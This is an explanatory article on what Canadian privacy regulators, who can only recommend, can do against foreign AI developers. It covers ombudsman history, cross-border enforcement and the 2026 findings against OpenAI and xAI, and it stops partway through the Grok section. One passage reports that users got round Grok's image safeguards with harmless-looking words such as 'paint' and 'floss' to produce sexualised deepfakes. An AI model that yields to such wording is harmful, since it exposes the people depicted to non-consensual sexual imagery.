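# What happens when a foreign AI developer ignores a regulator with no binding powers

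## Regulators that can only recommend, and why borders matter

In June 2026 Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked the American company xAI to suspend an AI image generator. The company declined, and he said he could not force it to comply. People had used the generator, part of the chatbot Grok, to make sexualised images of real women and children without their consent. In BetaKit's news report *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*, Dufresne explains that his office cannot issue orders or levy fines, and that going to court is "lengthy" and "expensive".

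Quite a few public bodies can investigate a company and publish advice but have no power of their own to make the company follow it. When such a regulator deals with a foreign developer, it faces two separate limits, which people often confuse. The first is domestic law, which might not give the regulator the power to order anything. The second is the border, since a state's officials and courts have little force outside its territory even when they have ample powers at home. A parliament can remove the domestic limit by passing a new statute, but it can do much less about the border.

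### From Swedish judges to Canadian companies

Canada's Privacy Commissioner is a kind of ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints and tries to persuade the organisation at fault to put things right. The word is Swedish for a deputy or representative. King Charles XII appointed the first one in 1713 to watch over judges and officials on his behalf, after his administration had fallen into disorder during his almost thirteen years abroad. In 1809, having just deposed another king, Sweden created a parliamentary ombudsman, an official independent of the crown, and other countries later copied that office.

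That original ombudsman could do much more than recommend. According to the Parliamentary Ombudsmen's *The Office was established in 1809*, he was a prosecutor, and at first he either shelved a case or took the official to court. Admonitions for minor offences came later, and the Swedish parliament formally recognised them only in 1915. Axberger (2009), a serving Swedish ombudsman when he wrote *The Original Recipe*, explains that an official who admitted breaking the law could get off with published criticism, while one who disputed the ombudsman's judgment faced prosecution, partly because the official had a right to a trial. The threat of prosecution backed the ombudsman's criticism for a long time, but Sweden cut back the criminal liability of its officials in the 1970s and the office became mainly an adviser. Axberger reports that its decisions are still "almost surprisingly well respected",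 though he is describing public servants in a small country who work under the same parliament that elects the ombudsman.

Finland created a similar office in 1919 and Denmark in 1955, according to nordics.info, a reference site on the Nordic countries. Canada followed the same pattern when it set up federal commissioners for official languages, access to information and privacy to watch government departments. In 2000, Parliament passed the *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (PIPEDA), which gave the Privacy Commissioner oversight of private companies too, with an ombudsman's powers. Stoddart (2005), then Privacy Commissioner, called this a "novel application" of the model in her essay *Cherry Picking Among Apples and Oranges*. It was also unusual because Canadian legislators normally regulate an industry through a tribunal or agency that can make binding decisions,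 according to *Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (Houle and Sossin, 2010), a study commissioned by the Commissioner's office.

Stoddart defended the choice by arguing that a company is more likely to change its habits if it agrees to a solution than if a judge imposes one. She acknowledged that each side has to believe a negotiated settlement will serve it better than an imposed one, and that the process fails if either thinks it can win outright. Scassa (2019), in *Moving on From the Ombuds Model for Data Protection in Canada*, thinks the model suits small disputes between one person and one organisation but works particularly badly against actors in bad faith, who have no obligation to follow the ombudsman's recommendations.

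A government department that ignores an ombudsman also has to face the legislature, which receives the ombudsman's reports and votes on the department's budget. Companies face less of this pressure, especially foreign ones. xAI answers to no such body in Canada. The Commissioner can report xAI's refusal to Parliament, but Parliament's main recourse is to change the law.

### A ladder of powers

The phrase "no binding powers" covers regulators in very different positions, so it helps to list the powers a regulator might have, roughly from weakest to strongest, and check which ones Canada's Privacy Commissioner holds.

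| Power | What it allows | Canada's Privacy Commissioner under PIPEDA |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request documents, changes or a temporary halt | Yes |
| Compel information | Demand records and sworn evidence, enter business premises | Yes |
| Publish | Name the company and describe what it did | Yes, within confidentiality rules |
| Recommend | Set out what the company should change | Yes |
| Apply to a court | Ask a judge to order what the company has refused | Yes, after an investigation |
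| Order | Require the company to act or stop, with penalties for disobedience | No |
| Fine | Impose a money penalty without first going to court | No |
| Block | Cut a service off from users in the country | No |

The Commissioner has strong powers to investigate. He can summon witnesses, take evidence on oath and require a company to hand over records, to the same extent as a superior court, and he can enter any business premises. He must report within a year of the complaint, and the report may ask the company to describe what it has done about the recommendations or explain why it has done nothing. His authority over the company ends there, and any order must come from a court. A complainant has a year from receiving the report to apply to the Federal Court, or longer if the court allows. The Commissioner can apply on behalf of a complainant who consents, and complaints he opened himself,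 as he did with Grok, can also go to court. The court can order the company to correct its practices and publish a notice of what it is doing, and it can award damages.

The Commissioner must therefore go to court to get an order, which is a heavy burden because the court hears the matter afresh. Scassa explains that both sides may bring new evidence and arguments and that the judge owes no deference to the Commissioner's findings. A company that lost before the regulator can argue its whole case again and continue the disputed conduct in the meantime. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot*, Dufresne (2026) wants Parliament to close this gap by giving his office the power to issue binding orders and impose administrative penalties, which are fines that a regulator sets itself, usually subject to appeal.

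Publication is less simple than the table suggests. PIPEDA requires the Commissioner to keep what he learns in an investigation confidential, and in 2005 Stoddart's office released only short, anonymous summaries of most cases. She treated naming a company as an exception for cases where the public interest outweighed that duty. The report on Grok names X Corp. and xAI and sets out their arguments at length, so the office can use the same statutory power to send a private letter or publish a finding.

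Most AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models, have less power than the Privacy Commissioner. They can make requests and publish findings but cannot compel a company to hand anything over. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, is among the more powerful regulators. It can fine platforms under the Online Safety Act, Britain's law on harmful online content. Katten's law firm note *A Byrne Storm Is Brewing* also lists measures that reduce a platform's traffic wherever it is based, criminal penalties for some breaches, and court proceedings over unpaid fines that can end in the seizure of British assets.

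### Making law, judging and enforcing

Borders limit some of these powers more than others. Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* defines the three kinds of jurisdiction that lawyers distinguish: the authority to make law that applies to some person or conduct; the authority to apply that law to a case, generally through courts; and the authority to compel obedience, generally through police. International law gives states wide latitude to make law. A state needs only a "genuine connection" to what it regulates, and many states apply their competition law to foreign companies whose conduct distorts the domestic market. But the authority to compel, called enforcement jurisdiction, normally ends at the border.

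Canada's connection requirement is the "real and substantial connection" test. PIPEDA has no clear rule on whether it applies to foreign companies, so judges have worked out when it does. A foreign company falls under the Act if its activities are closely enough connected to Canada and people there, and no single fact is decisive.

One case about a Romanian website involved all three kinds of jurisdiction. Sebastian Radulescu ran Globe24h.com from Constanta. He copied Canadian court and tribunal decisions, which mention divorces, illnesses and bankruptcies, onto the site and let search engines index them, so a search for a person's name might bring them up. He then charged people to take them down. The Commissioner's office investigated complaints from 27 people and found them justified in June 2015. One complainant, A.T., whose old labour dispute had appeared in search results, then went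 to the Federal Court.

In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), a Federal Court judge held that Canadian law applied even though Radulescu and his server were both in Romania. Bloomberg Law's *Federal Court of Canada Finds PIPEDA Has Extraterritorial Application* gives the three main reasons: the material came from Canadian legal websites, the site targeted Canadians by advertising access to Canadian case law, and Canadians were harmed. The court could also judge the case. A.T. served the papers in Romania under an international convention, and the hearing went ahead without Radulescu, who never appeared. IAPP's *Globe24h PIPEDA ruling should be no surprise* notes that the court declared he had broken the law, ordered him to remove the decisions, and awarded $5,000 in damages.

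Enforcement was harder, because no Canadian officer has authority to seize a server in Constanta. The Romanian data protection authority did have power there, and it had already fined Radulescu under Romanian law in October 2014. His appeal was still pending when the Canadian court heard A.T.'s case.

The same test easily brings American AI developers under Canadian privacy law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's report on Grok, *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), cites paying subscribers in Canada, terms of service that cover Canadian users, and personal information moving between the two countries, among other reasons. X Corp. had about 8.8 million daily users in Canada and xAI about 1.3 million. The office relied on Globe24h for the point that a company needs no physical presence in the country. Mondaq's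 *Beyond Borders* reports that a British Columbia court has since taken the same approach to that province's privacy law and found that it covers Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company that had supplied the province's police.

Even a regulator's power to compel information is weaker against foreign companies. A Canadian complainant asked the Commissioner to investigate Abika.com, a business run by a Wyoming company, and she refused because she could not compel American organisations to produce evidence. In *Lawson v. Accusearch Inc* (2007), the Federal Court sent the complaint back to her. The judge held that she had confused her power to investigate with how effective the investigation was likely to be, and that she could still pursue the Canadian sources of the company's information. He did not suggest that she could subpoena anyone in Wyoming. If a company has no people or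 records in Canada, the Commissioner can in practice only ask it for documents.

### Why a fine stops at the border

A regulator that tries to collect an unpaid fine through the courts of the company's home country will usually be refused. For a regulator dealing with xAI, the American version of this rule matters most. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic account of it in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892), quoting an earlier chief justice: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." The reasoning is that only the state whose laws were broken can define, prosecute or pardon the offence, and its laws have force elsewhere only as far as other states allow.

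The rule covers monetary penalties as well as prison sentences, but *Huntington* is best known for marking where it ends. Collis Huntington had lent $100,000 to a New York company. One of its directors, Henry Attrill, had sworn that the shareholders had paid in all of its capital when they had paid in none. New York law made a director who signed such a false certificate liable for the company's debts. Huntington won a judgment in New York and tried to collect on it in Maryland, but the state's highest court refused to enforce it because it saw Attrill's liability as a penalty. The Supreme Court disagreed. It held that the test is whether the law punishes a wrong to the public or gives a remedy to an injured individual, and that Huntington, as an unpaid creditor, was seeking a remedy.

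A regulator's fine falls on the unenforceable side of that line. The regulator cannot get round the rule by first having a court at home turn the fine into a judgment. An opinion quoted in the American state case *State ex rel. County of Faulkner v. Bowen* explains that otherwise any state could make its penal laws effective everywhere by putting its claim "into the shape of a judgment".

American courts can also refuse to enforce a foreign judgment that conflicts with American public policy. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fair Use, the First Amendment, and the Enforcement of Foreign Judgments* (2022) describes how they refused to enforce foreign libel judgments in the 1990s because the Constitution protects free speech, a practice that Congress wrote into statute in 2010. A foreign regulator that penalises a company over text or images should expect the same objection.

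Dufresne wants the power to impose fines, which are the kind of debt American courts are least willing to collect. A.T.'s $5,000 would be easier to enforce in the United States under the *Huntington* test because it was compensation to a private person. The power to fine would still be useful against a company with staff, assets, a subsidiary or a legal representative in Canada. X Corp. has a registered company there, but the Commissioner's report mentions none for xAI.

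### Four kinds of non-compliance

News reports tend to describe any clash of this sort as a company "defying" a regulator, a word that covers at least four situations with different legal consequences.

xAI refused a recommendation. Refusing advice is not in itself an offence, although the conduct that the advice concerned may well be, and Dufresne maintains that the company is still breaking the law. It was also a partial refusal, since xAI turned down the suspension and accepted the office's four other recommendations.

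Disobeying an order is itself a breach, whatever one thinks of the original conduct, and normally brings a further penalty. But the regulator may not be able to collect that penalty. Statement's *Ofcom Seeks to Enforce 4chan Fine in the US*, for example, describes Ofcom's attempt to recover fines totalling $700,000 from the American forum 4chan.

A company can also agree to something and then not do it. Radulescu told the Commissioner's office in July 2014 that he no longer charged for removing personal information. In October one of the complainants reported that Radulescu had offered to delete decisions for 200 euros each. A broken promise is easy to miss because the regulator will have counted the company among those that complied. The office learned of this one only because a complainant came forward. xAI also made promises when it accepted the four recommendations, and the Commissioner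 says he will monitor them.

Finally, a company may refuse a request for access, for instance when an AI safety institute asks to test a model before its release. If the institute works by consent, the company breaks no rule by refusing. The public at least learned from the Grok investigation what the Commissioner thought was wrong with the product. An institute that never sees the model has no findings or recommendations to publish, and may be able to report only the refusal.

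## Why a company might follow advice it can refuse

Companies often follow advice they could refuse. According to Stoddart, mediation or early resolution settled 47% of PIPEDA complaints in 2004, and Scassa reports that 66% ended in early resolution in 2017–18. Even xAI accepted four of the five recommendations about Grok. But it is easy to agree to a small change, and these figures don't measure how much the companies gave up.

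Views differ on why a company would accept advice that costs it a lot of money. On the persuasion view, investigation, publicity and cooperation achieve most of what binding orders would. On the powers view, companies take a regulator seriously only if it can issue orders and fines. On the leverage view, the outcome depends mostly on what the country can withhold from the company, such as access to customers, and much less on the regulator's legal powers.

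### Reasoning with companies

Stoddart's defence of the ombudsman model draws on Stephen Owen, who was ombudsman of British Columbia from 1986 to 1992. Owen thought that reasoning changes how people think, so its effects outlast the case. He expected voluntary solutions to be "self-regulating and enduring", since people on good terms can adjust them when circumstances change. Stoddart admits that Owen's experience came from disputes between citizens and the state. To extend the argument to business, she cites the political scientist Colin Bennett, who observed that privacy regulators seldom meet open resistance and that most disagreements are about how to interpret the rules.

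A witness told members of Parliament in April 2017 that the ombudsman model was "very close to an effective order-making power" (openparliament.ca, 2017). The witness reasoned that the Commissioner already obtains, by agreement at the end of an investigation, much of what the office would otherwise order.

Some of the better evidence for this view comes from *Responsive Regulation* (1992) by the American lawyer Ian Ayres and the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite, who do not fully share it. The book reports that inspectors in places that never prosecuted nursing homes still got profit-making homes to agree to costly changes surprisingly often. Managers said they agreed because it was the law, or because they shared the inspector's view of what was best for the residents. The inspectors were dealing face to face with people who saw those residents every day, and a regulator writing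 to a developer in another country has neither advantage.

If the persuasion view is right, companies should accept expensive recommendations as well as cheap ones. A regulator that can only recommend should also get roughly the same changes from a company as one that can issue orders.

### Persuasion with sanctions behind it

Ayres and Braithwaite want regulators to begin with persuasion and then respond to how the company behaves, an approach they call responsive regulation. The regulator cooperates while the company cooperates, punishes it when it cheats, and forgives it when it reforms. The political scientist John Scholz had already reached this strategy, known as tit-for-tat, by modelling regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to cheat although both do better if neither cheats.

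They give practical reasons for starting with persuasion. Punishment is expensive, and an inspectorate that prosecutes every mine owner will spend more time in court than inspecting mines. Punishment also insults managers who meant to obey and encourages companies to hunt for loopholes. Where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, they think regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion anyway.

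Braithwaite's 1989 paper *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* arranges a regulator's enforcement steps as a pyramid. In his example, the regulator starts with persuasion, then moves to a warning letter, a civil penalty, prosecution, shutting the plant or suspending its licence, and finally revoking the licence. Most cases should end at the bottom, because companies can see what lies above. Without the upper levels, he warns, both persuasion and self-regulation are less likely to work. The middle levels matter too, because a regulator whose only weapon is drastic, such as taking a television station off the air, will hardly ever dare to use it, and companies know that.

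Chester Bowles, who worked in the American price control office during the Second World War, reckoned that 20% of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey, but only if the threat against the dishonest 5% was credible. Ayres and Braithwaite cite this estimate, but the exact shares mean little because they are one administrator's impressions of wartime shopkeepers and manufacturers. Braithwaite and his colleagues also sorted 96 Australian regulators by how they enforced the law and found a group, including the central bank, that had enormous powers but almost never used them. He concedes that the data could not measure whether these regulators achieved more than the others.

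The enforcement pyramid of Canada's Privacy Commissioner has no step between publishing a report and applying to a court. But publication might be a stronger sanction than it looks. Braithwaite had earlier interviewed executives of large corporations that had been through scandals, and they cared deeply about their reputations even though serious financial damage was uncommon. Ayres and Braithwaite conclude that bad publicity can serve as the punishment in tit-for-tat. On their account, a regulator that can only make recommendations can do reasonably well only against a company that cares what people in the regulator's country think of it.

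### The arithmetic of refusing

The powers view usually starts from the idea that people weigh what they gain by breaking a rule against the likely punishment. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker argues that people offend when they expect to do better that way than by spending their time and resources on something else. Suppose an offence brings in Y, conviction costs f, and the chance of conviction is p. The offender's expected utility is p·U(Y − f) + (1 − p)·U(Y), where U translates money into satisfaction. FindLaw, a legal reference site, summarises the theory as implying that raising either the probability or the severity of punishment can make an offence no longer worthwhile. Becker noted that people with judicial experience generally thought the probability mattered more, but he knew of no prominent theory that explained why.

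The same reasoning can describe a company deciding what to do with a regulator's advice. It complies when

C < p·q·L/(1 + r)^t + R

C is the cost of complying, p is the chance that a court or regulator eventually rules against the company, L is what the company would then lose, and q is the chance that anyone can collect it. The company discounts that loss at a yearly rate r because it arrives t years later. R is the damage that refusing does to the company's reputation. Becker's formula has no q because he was writing about offenders whom the state can punish once it has convicted them.

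The figures in the table are invented and are in millions of dollars. In every row, C is 10, p is 0.3, r is 10% and R is 2.

| Situation | L | t | q | Right-hand side | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court award after a slow case | 20 | 6 years | 1 | 5.4 | Refuse |
| Fine from the regulator | 100 | 3 years | 1 | 24.5 | Comply |
| The same fine, with most assets out of reach | 100 | 3 years | 0.1 | 4.3 | Refuse |

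In the first row, a 30% chance of losing 20 is an expected loss of 6. Six years of discounting cuts that to about 3.4, and the damage to reputation brings the total to 5.4. Obeying costs 10, so the company refuses. Publicity alone could change its decision only if the damage to its reputation were above 6.6, over three times the assumed figure. In the second row the fine is larger and comes sooner, so the company easily decides to obey, as the powers view would expect. In the third row the law is the same, but the company refuses, and would do so unless the chance of collection rose above roughly 35%. At q = 0 the fine adds nothing to the total, so a regulator with huge fines on paper would have no more influence over the company than one that can only publish a report.

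The inequality leaves out several things. The most important is probably the gain from postponing compliance. If a company must eventually spend 10 to comply, waiting six years reduces the cost to about 5.6 in today's money, and the disputed product may earn money in the meantime, so refusal is more attractive than the table suggests. Some employees, like the nursing home managers, want to obey the law whatever it costs, which makes refusal less attractive. The company's home government may resent the foreign demands and take the company's side, or may press it to settle. Complying in a small country can also cost more than it seems to if regulators elsewhere then ask for the same thing.

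A company can also weigh each recommendation separately, accepting those that are easy to follow and refusing the one that would burden it most. A high acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence for the persuasion view unless one knows how burdensome the accepted recommendations were.

### The case for powers

Houle and Sossin's study for the Commissioner's office examined whether the ombudsman model was working in the private sector. *OPC's resumé of the report, Powers and Functions of the Ombudsman* (2011), from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, describes their verdict as a "mixed grade". They found that the office had raised compliance by working with big industries such as banking and insurance. It had much less success with small and medium-sized businesses, which tended to see privacy as a cost with little benefit. Houle and Sossin thought only a threat to profits would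 move these businesses. They recommended a limited power to make orders and impose fines, and expected the threat of using it to have far more effect than its actual use.

The study offers weak support for using these powers against a foreign technology giant. Houle and Sossin thought order-making might not be "as necessary" for large companies, and that with Google or Facebook, media attention mattered as much to the office's effectiveness as any regulatory power. They also relied heavily on interviews, in which industry groups mostly liked the existing system and pointed to the Federal Court as the ultimate means of enforcement, while most other respondents wanted stronger powers. The complaint statistics couldn't settle the question either, because Houle and Sossin judged them open to too many interpretations.

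Scassa answers that the distinction between large and small companies is outdated. She thinks regulators may now need stronger tools for large companies too, at least those whose business depends on personal data, because "non-compliance becomes a business option" when profits are enormous and breaking the law costs nothing.

Successive commissioners came to support stronger powers. In May 2009 Stoddart told members of Parliament that she had not asked for order-making power because it "would not be a quick fix" (openparliament.ca, 2009). By May 2013 she had changed her position, and she used her last keynote as commissioner to ask for stronger enforcement powers (Pfeifle, 2013). Her office released *The Case for Reforming the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2013) alongside the speech. Her successor, Daniel Therrien, told Parliament that proactive enforcement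 and demonstrable accountability were far more likely to secure compliance than the ombudsman model. Regulators have an interest in gaining power, so these requests are not neutral evidence. Stoddart's request is stronger evidence than most because she had spent years explaining why the office did not need such powers.

Parliament has not yet granted the request. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that a bill introduced in June 2026 would allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of global revenue, though the Commissioner would not enforce it.

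The powers view predicts that when two regulators object to the same conduct, a company will comply with the one that can issue orders and fines but not the other. It also predicts that companies will start behaving better once a legislature grants such powers, before the regulator uses them.

### What the country can withhold

A company that dislikes a country's demands can obey, refuse or leave the country. Suppose that in the second row of the table the company's whole business in the country is worth 8, and that leaving would free it from the fine. Obeying costs 10, refusing costs 24.5 and leaving costs 8, so it leaves. Doubling the fine would make no difference. If its business there were worth 500, it would obey.

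The leverage view centres on this comparison. Unlike the powers view, it includes sanctions that are not legal penalties or that come from someone other than the regulator. If a government is a big customer, or controls land and electricity that the company wants for its data centres, even polite advice from an official with no powers could influence the company.

Companies can also threaten to limit their services in a country. Meta removed news from its platforms in Canada after Parliament passed the Online News Act, and Facebook saw no drop in user activity, according to a page from the business school HEC Montréal. An AI developer can take the milder step of releasing a model later in a strict country than elsewhere. Such threats work best when the country needs the service more than the company needs that market.

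Braithwaite (2005), in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*, suggests that a weak regulator might make up for its lack of leverage by escalating through allies, such as campaign groups, professional bodies, journalists and the agencies of stronger states, and by playing one strong power off against another. He was thinking of poor countries with few inspectors. He points out that companies can also escalate, by going to court or mobilising political support. A Canadian regulator that investigates alongside a European one in effect gains leverage from the company's interest in a much larger market.

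If the leverage view is right, we should expect a company to yield to a regulator in a large market and resist one in a small market, even when the two have identical powers. A fine against a company with no assets or operations in the country should also achieve little more than a recommendation.

### Whether companies tell a harmless regulator more

One argument against giving a regulator the power to punish is that companies may then tell it less. Stoddart argued that confidentiality lets a company be self-critical in front of an investigator. Scassa wants to abandon the ombudsman model, but she agrees that companies may be readier to admit mistakes and ask for advice when they don't face heavy fines, prosecution or public naming. She sees the same reasoning behind the rule that the Federal Court hears each case afresh. If judges deferred to the Commissioner's findings, companies might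 be less willing to cooperate or make concessions during the investigation.

*Canada's privacy commissioner calls into question ombudsman model* (2012) quotes Houle as calling limited fines "contrary to the very foundation of the ombudsman model", which works by consensus, even though she had recommended them. A witness whose undated testimony appears on openparliament.ca worried that a regulator that can issue orders would find it harder to invite businesses to discuss new products early. The same witness added that many organisations with stronger powers still manage to hold such talks.

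However, a company can withdraw voluntary cooperation whenever it likes, and it is most likely to do so when the information has become damaging, which is when the regulator needs it most. A body that depends on goodwill may therefore learn about many small problems but miss a serious one. Publicly naming a company is the main sanction available to a body that can only make recommendations, and a company that expects to be named has another reason to withhold information.

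Provincial experience in Canada suggests that binding powers make companies less candid with a regulator, but by less than critics fear. Houle and Sossin compared the federal office with commissioners in Quebec, Ontario, British Columbia and Alberta, who had the same investigative powers but could also issue final decisions. Those commissioners still preferred to conciliate, and businesses in the provinces that regulated the private sector adapted without significant trouble. But those businesses were local, and the commissioners could compel them to produce records. A foreign developer can keep its records outside a regulator's jurisdiction.

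## Canada's Privacy Commissioner, OpenAI and xAI in 2026

In May and June 2026, Canada's Privacy Commissioner published findings against two American AI developers, OpenAI and xAI. Both had given him much information that he would have struggled to compel. OpenAI let investigators interview employees at its San Francisco headquarters, and xAI shared its internal privacy assessment of Grok. Both companies rejected his conclusions but agreed to some of what he asked for. The findings are detailed enough to compare what each company accepted with what it avoided.

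### The ChatGPT investigation

The federal office opened a case on OpenAI in April 2023, about five months after ChatGPT's release, because someone complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. A month later it closed that complaint and began a wider joint investigation with the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Each office applied its own law, and only the federal one could not issue orders. The four offices reported their findings on 6 May 2026 in *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta, 2026). The findings cover only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT when the investigation began.

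OpenAI disputed the offices' jurisdiction, arguing that Canadian law could not apply to anything it did before releasing ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, because until then it had no establishment or employees in the country. That would have excluded the training of the original model. The offices answered that OpenAI had built ChatGPT partly from personal information about people in Canada or from Canadian websites, and that it still held and used that data. They also pointed to its Canadian customers. By January 2024, ChatGPT had several million monthly users and several hundred thousand paying subscribers in Canada.

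The offices accepted that developing ChatGPT was a legitimate purpose, but they objected to how OpenAI had gathered its training data. More than 99% of the text for pre-training, when a model learns general patterns of language, came from scraping publicly accessible websites. These included social media and discussion forums, where people mention their health and political views and sometimes write false things about each other. The offices found that OpenAI had collected much more personal information than it needed.

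OpenAI said it had implied consent, which a company infers from the circumstances without asking. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices rejected this because much of the information was sensitive, and people who had posted online before ChatGPT existed would not have expected a company to train a model on their posts. For similar reasons, the three offices thought OpenAI needed users' express consent before training on their chats.

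ChatGPT also made mistakes about people. OpenAI had tested its models' accuracy on subjects such as maths and history, but not on facts about individuals. One of its cofounders had told a magazine that the company's biggest concern before the launch was the model's habit of making things up, but that the team had decided it was "good to go" because it seemed somewhat more factual than other models. The offices cited this remark as a sign that OpenAI had released ChatGPT without properly addressing risks it knew about. They also found that OpenAI had released the models before finishing its policy on how long to keep personal information.

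Some of the problems had no easy technical solution. OpenAI explained that it could not remove one person's details from a trained model. If someone asks for their information to be deleted, OpenAI can stop ChatGPT from repeating it and filter it out of later training, but only after confirming that the information belongs to the person asking. This is often impossible when the person has a common name.

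### What OpenAI agreed to

The offices sent OpenAI a preliminary report with ten recommendations. OpenAI replied that it already complied with the law in most respects and described changes it had made during the investigation. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and had built a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in training data before training. After more talks, OpenAI made further commitments, most with deadlines.

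| What the offices recommended | What OpenAI had done or promised to do |
|---|---|
| Stop collecting training data from sources full of personal information, such as social media and forums | Masks personal details after collecting the data; no promise to stop collecting it |
| Obtain valid consent, which generally means express consent if the information is sensitive or the use unexpected | More notices and explanations; no promise to ask people whose information it copies from websites |
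| Remove information collected without consent from existing models or show why this is impossible, and keep it out of new ones | Said removal was not feasible; retired the old models and filters the data for new ones |
| Show ChatGPT users a permanent, conspicuous warning about sharing sensitive information | A notice before the first prompt for people using the website without signing in, by 6 August 2026 |
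| Measure how accurate ChatGPT is about people, and link to sources | New tests of factual accuracy, and a web search feature that cites sources when active |
| Tell the public what kinds of data train the models | A blog post for Canadians at once and a fuller article by 6 August 2026 |
| Make the files that users get when they ask for their own data easier to read | Promised by 6 November 2026 |
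| Adopt a policy on keeping and deleting personal information | Adopted one; a report on the security of archived training data by 6 November 2026 |

OpenAI did nearly everything the offices asked when they wanted an explanation or a minor procedural change, but it made no commitment on the two requests that would have changed where its data comes from. The offices acknowledged that the commitments "vary in many respects" from the recommendations, and judged each by whether it served the recommendation's purpose. Masking partly does, since a model can't repeat a phone number that wasn't in its training data. But OpenAI still collects the number without the person's consent.

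OpenAI also promised to test a safeguard that would make its models refuse to give the names or birth dates of public figures' children. It promised to send the offices quarterly reports, with evidence, until it has kept every commitment. It did not promise to make those reports public, so outsiders may not learn whether it met the August and November deadlines. The company did publish the blog post for Canadians, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

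### Why four regulators reached different conclusions

OpenAI gave all four offices the same commitments. The federal office upheld the complaint but declared it "conditionally resolved", meaning it considers the problems solved provided OpenAI does what it promised. British Columbia and Alberta upheld the complaint and left it unresolved. Quebec found the issues of purpose, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved, and those of consent and retention unresolved. It made no finding on openness or accuracy because its law is different.

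The federal Commissioner, who cannot issue orders, settled with OpenAI, while the regulators with more power did not. The offices attribute this to different consent rules in their laws rather than to their different powers. Under PIPEDA, the kind of consent a company needs depends on how sensitive the information is and what people would reasonably expect, and both can change. The federal office reasoned that the filter would remove much of the sensitive information, that the public now knows more about how companies train AI models, and that OpenAI had ended its excessive use of personal data by retiring the old models. On that reasoning, a practice that broke the law in 2022 can become acceptable without the company asking anyone for permission.

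The commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta said their more specific statutes left them less room for interpretation. They concluded that OpenAI had not obtained, and could not obtain, consent for the data it copied from websites. Under their laws, better filtering could not make up for the missing consent.

The provinces' conduct fits the offices' explanation. None of the three provinces issued an order alongside the findings. British Columbia and Alberta joined the federal office's recommendations and monitoring, even though they considered the central problem unsolved. Quebec added its own recommendations, including that OpenAI should not train on users' chats unless they opt in, and reserved the right to issue orders later.

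Part of the federal office's reasoning favours companies that launch first and explain later. People know about model training largely because ChatGPT became famous, so a company could launch a product that breaks the consent rule and then come closer to complying because the publicity changed what people expect. The office did not rely on public awareness alone, and it expects OpenAI's new notices to keep people informed.

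### How Grok came to undress people

The case against xAI and X Corp., which runs the social network X, concerned more recent events. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, Grok could generate images from August 2024. In March 2025 xAI gave this ability to the @Grok account, which replies to users in public threads on X, and about a month later it let people ask the account to edit existing pictures. Grok Imagine, the model at issue, replaced an earlier model in July 2025 and was better at preserving the face in the original photograph.

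On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those posted by other people. Within days, users were making large numbers of sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). The companies blamed "adversarial users" who got round the safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" and "floss".

Nobody has a reliable count of the sexualised images Grok produced. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit group, estimated that it made about 3 million between 29 December and 8 January, more than 23,000 of them showing children. X Corp. told the Commissioner's office that by 6 March it had removed 126 posts containing child sexual abuse material or intimate images made without consent, based on reports from users in Canada. xAI said it could not reliably produce a similar figure for the separate Grok app. The office took no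 position on the total but noted that the companies did not deny that such images existed.

xAI began restricting Grok's sexualised deepfakes before the Commissioner decided to investigate them, which matters for judging what he achieved. X Corp. says it started its crisis protocol on 28 December. On 8 January xAI blocked the @Grok account from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people, and the companies limited the account's image generation to paying subscribers. On 14 January xAI extended the block to the rest of X and to the Grok app. Dufresne decided to investigate the images that same day and his office notified the companies, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Privacy Commissioner of Canada expands investigation into social media platform X* (2026). He formally opened the two complaints on 15 January. His existing investigation of X Corp., begun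 in February 2025, concerned the use of Canadians' data to train AI.

The Commissioner therefore did not bring about the restrictions of 8 January. His role in those of 14 January is a little less clear, because his office mentions an update from the company after it learned of the investigation. But the companies had been working on the problem for over two weeks, amid worldwide press coverage, and it is hard to believe that a notice from Canada that day caused the change.

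Outside measurements also suggest that much of the improvement came before the Commissioner formally opened his case. AI Forensics, another nonprofit, analysed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated between 25 December and 1 January, and over half showed people in minimal clothing. By 13 or 14 January, the share in its samples was close to 10%. This is a rough measure, since a picture of someone in a swimsuit may be harmless and may not show a real person, but the drop was large.

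### Who made the images

The Commissioner held that PIPEDA applied, partly because xAI reported about 1.3 million daily users in Canada. He added that X and Grok could process pictures of Canadians who had never used either service.

The companies' main defence was that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. xAI argued that the person who types the request, rather than the company, collects and uses the information in the photograph. Both companies added that people use the tools for personal and artistic purposes, which PIPEDA does not regulate. OpenAI had made a similar argument about what ChatGPT writes, and the four offices had answered that the exemption for personal use protects individuals, not companies running commercial services.

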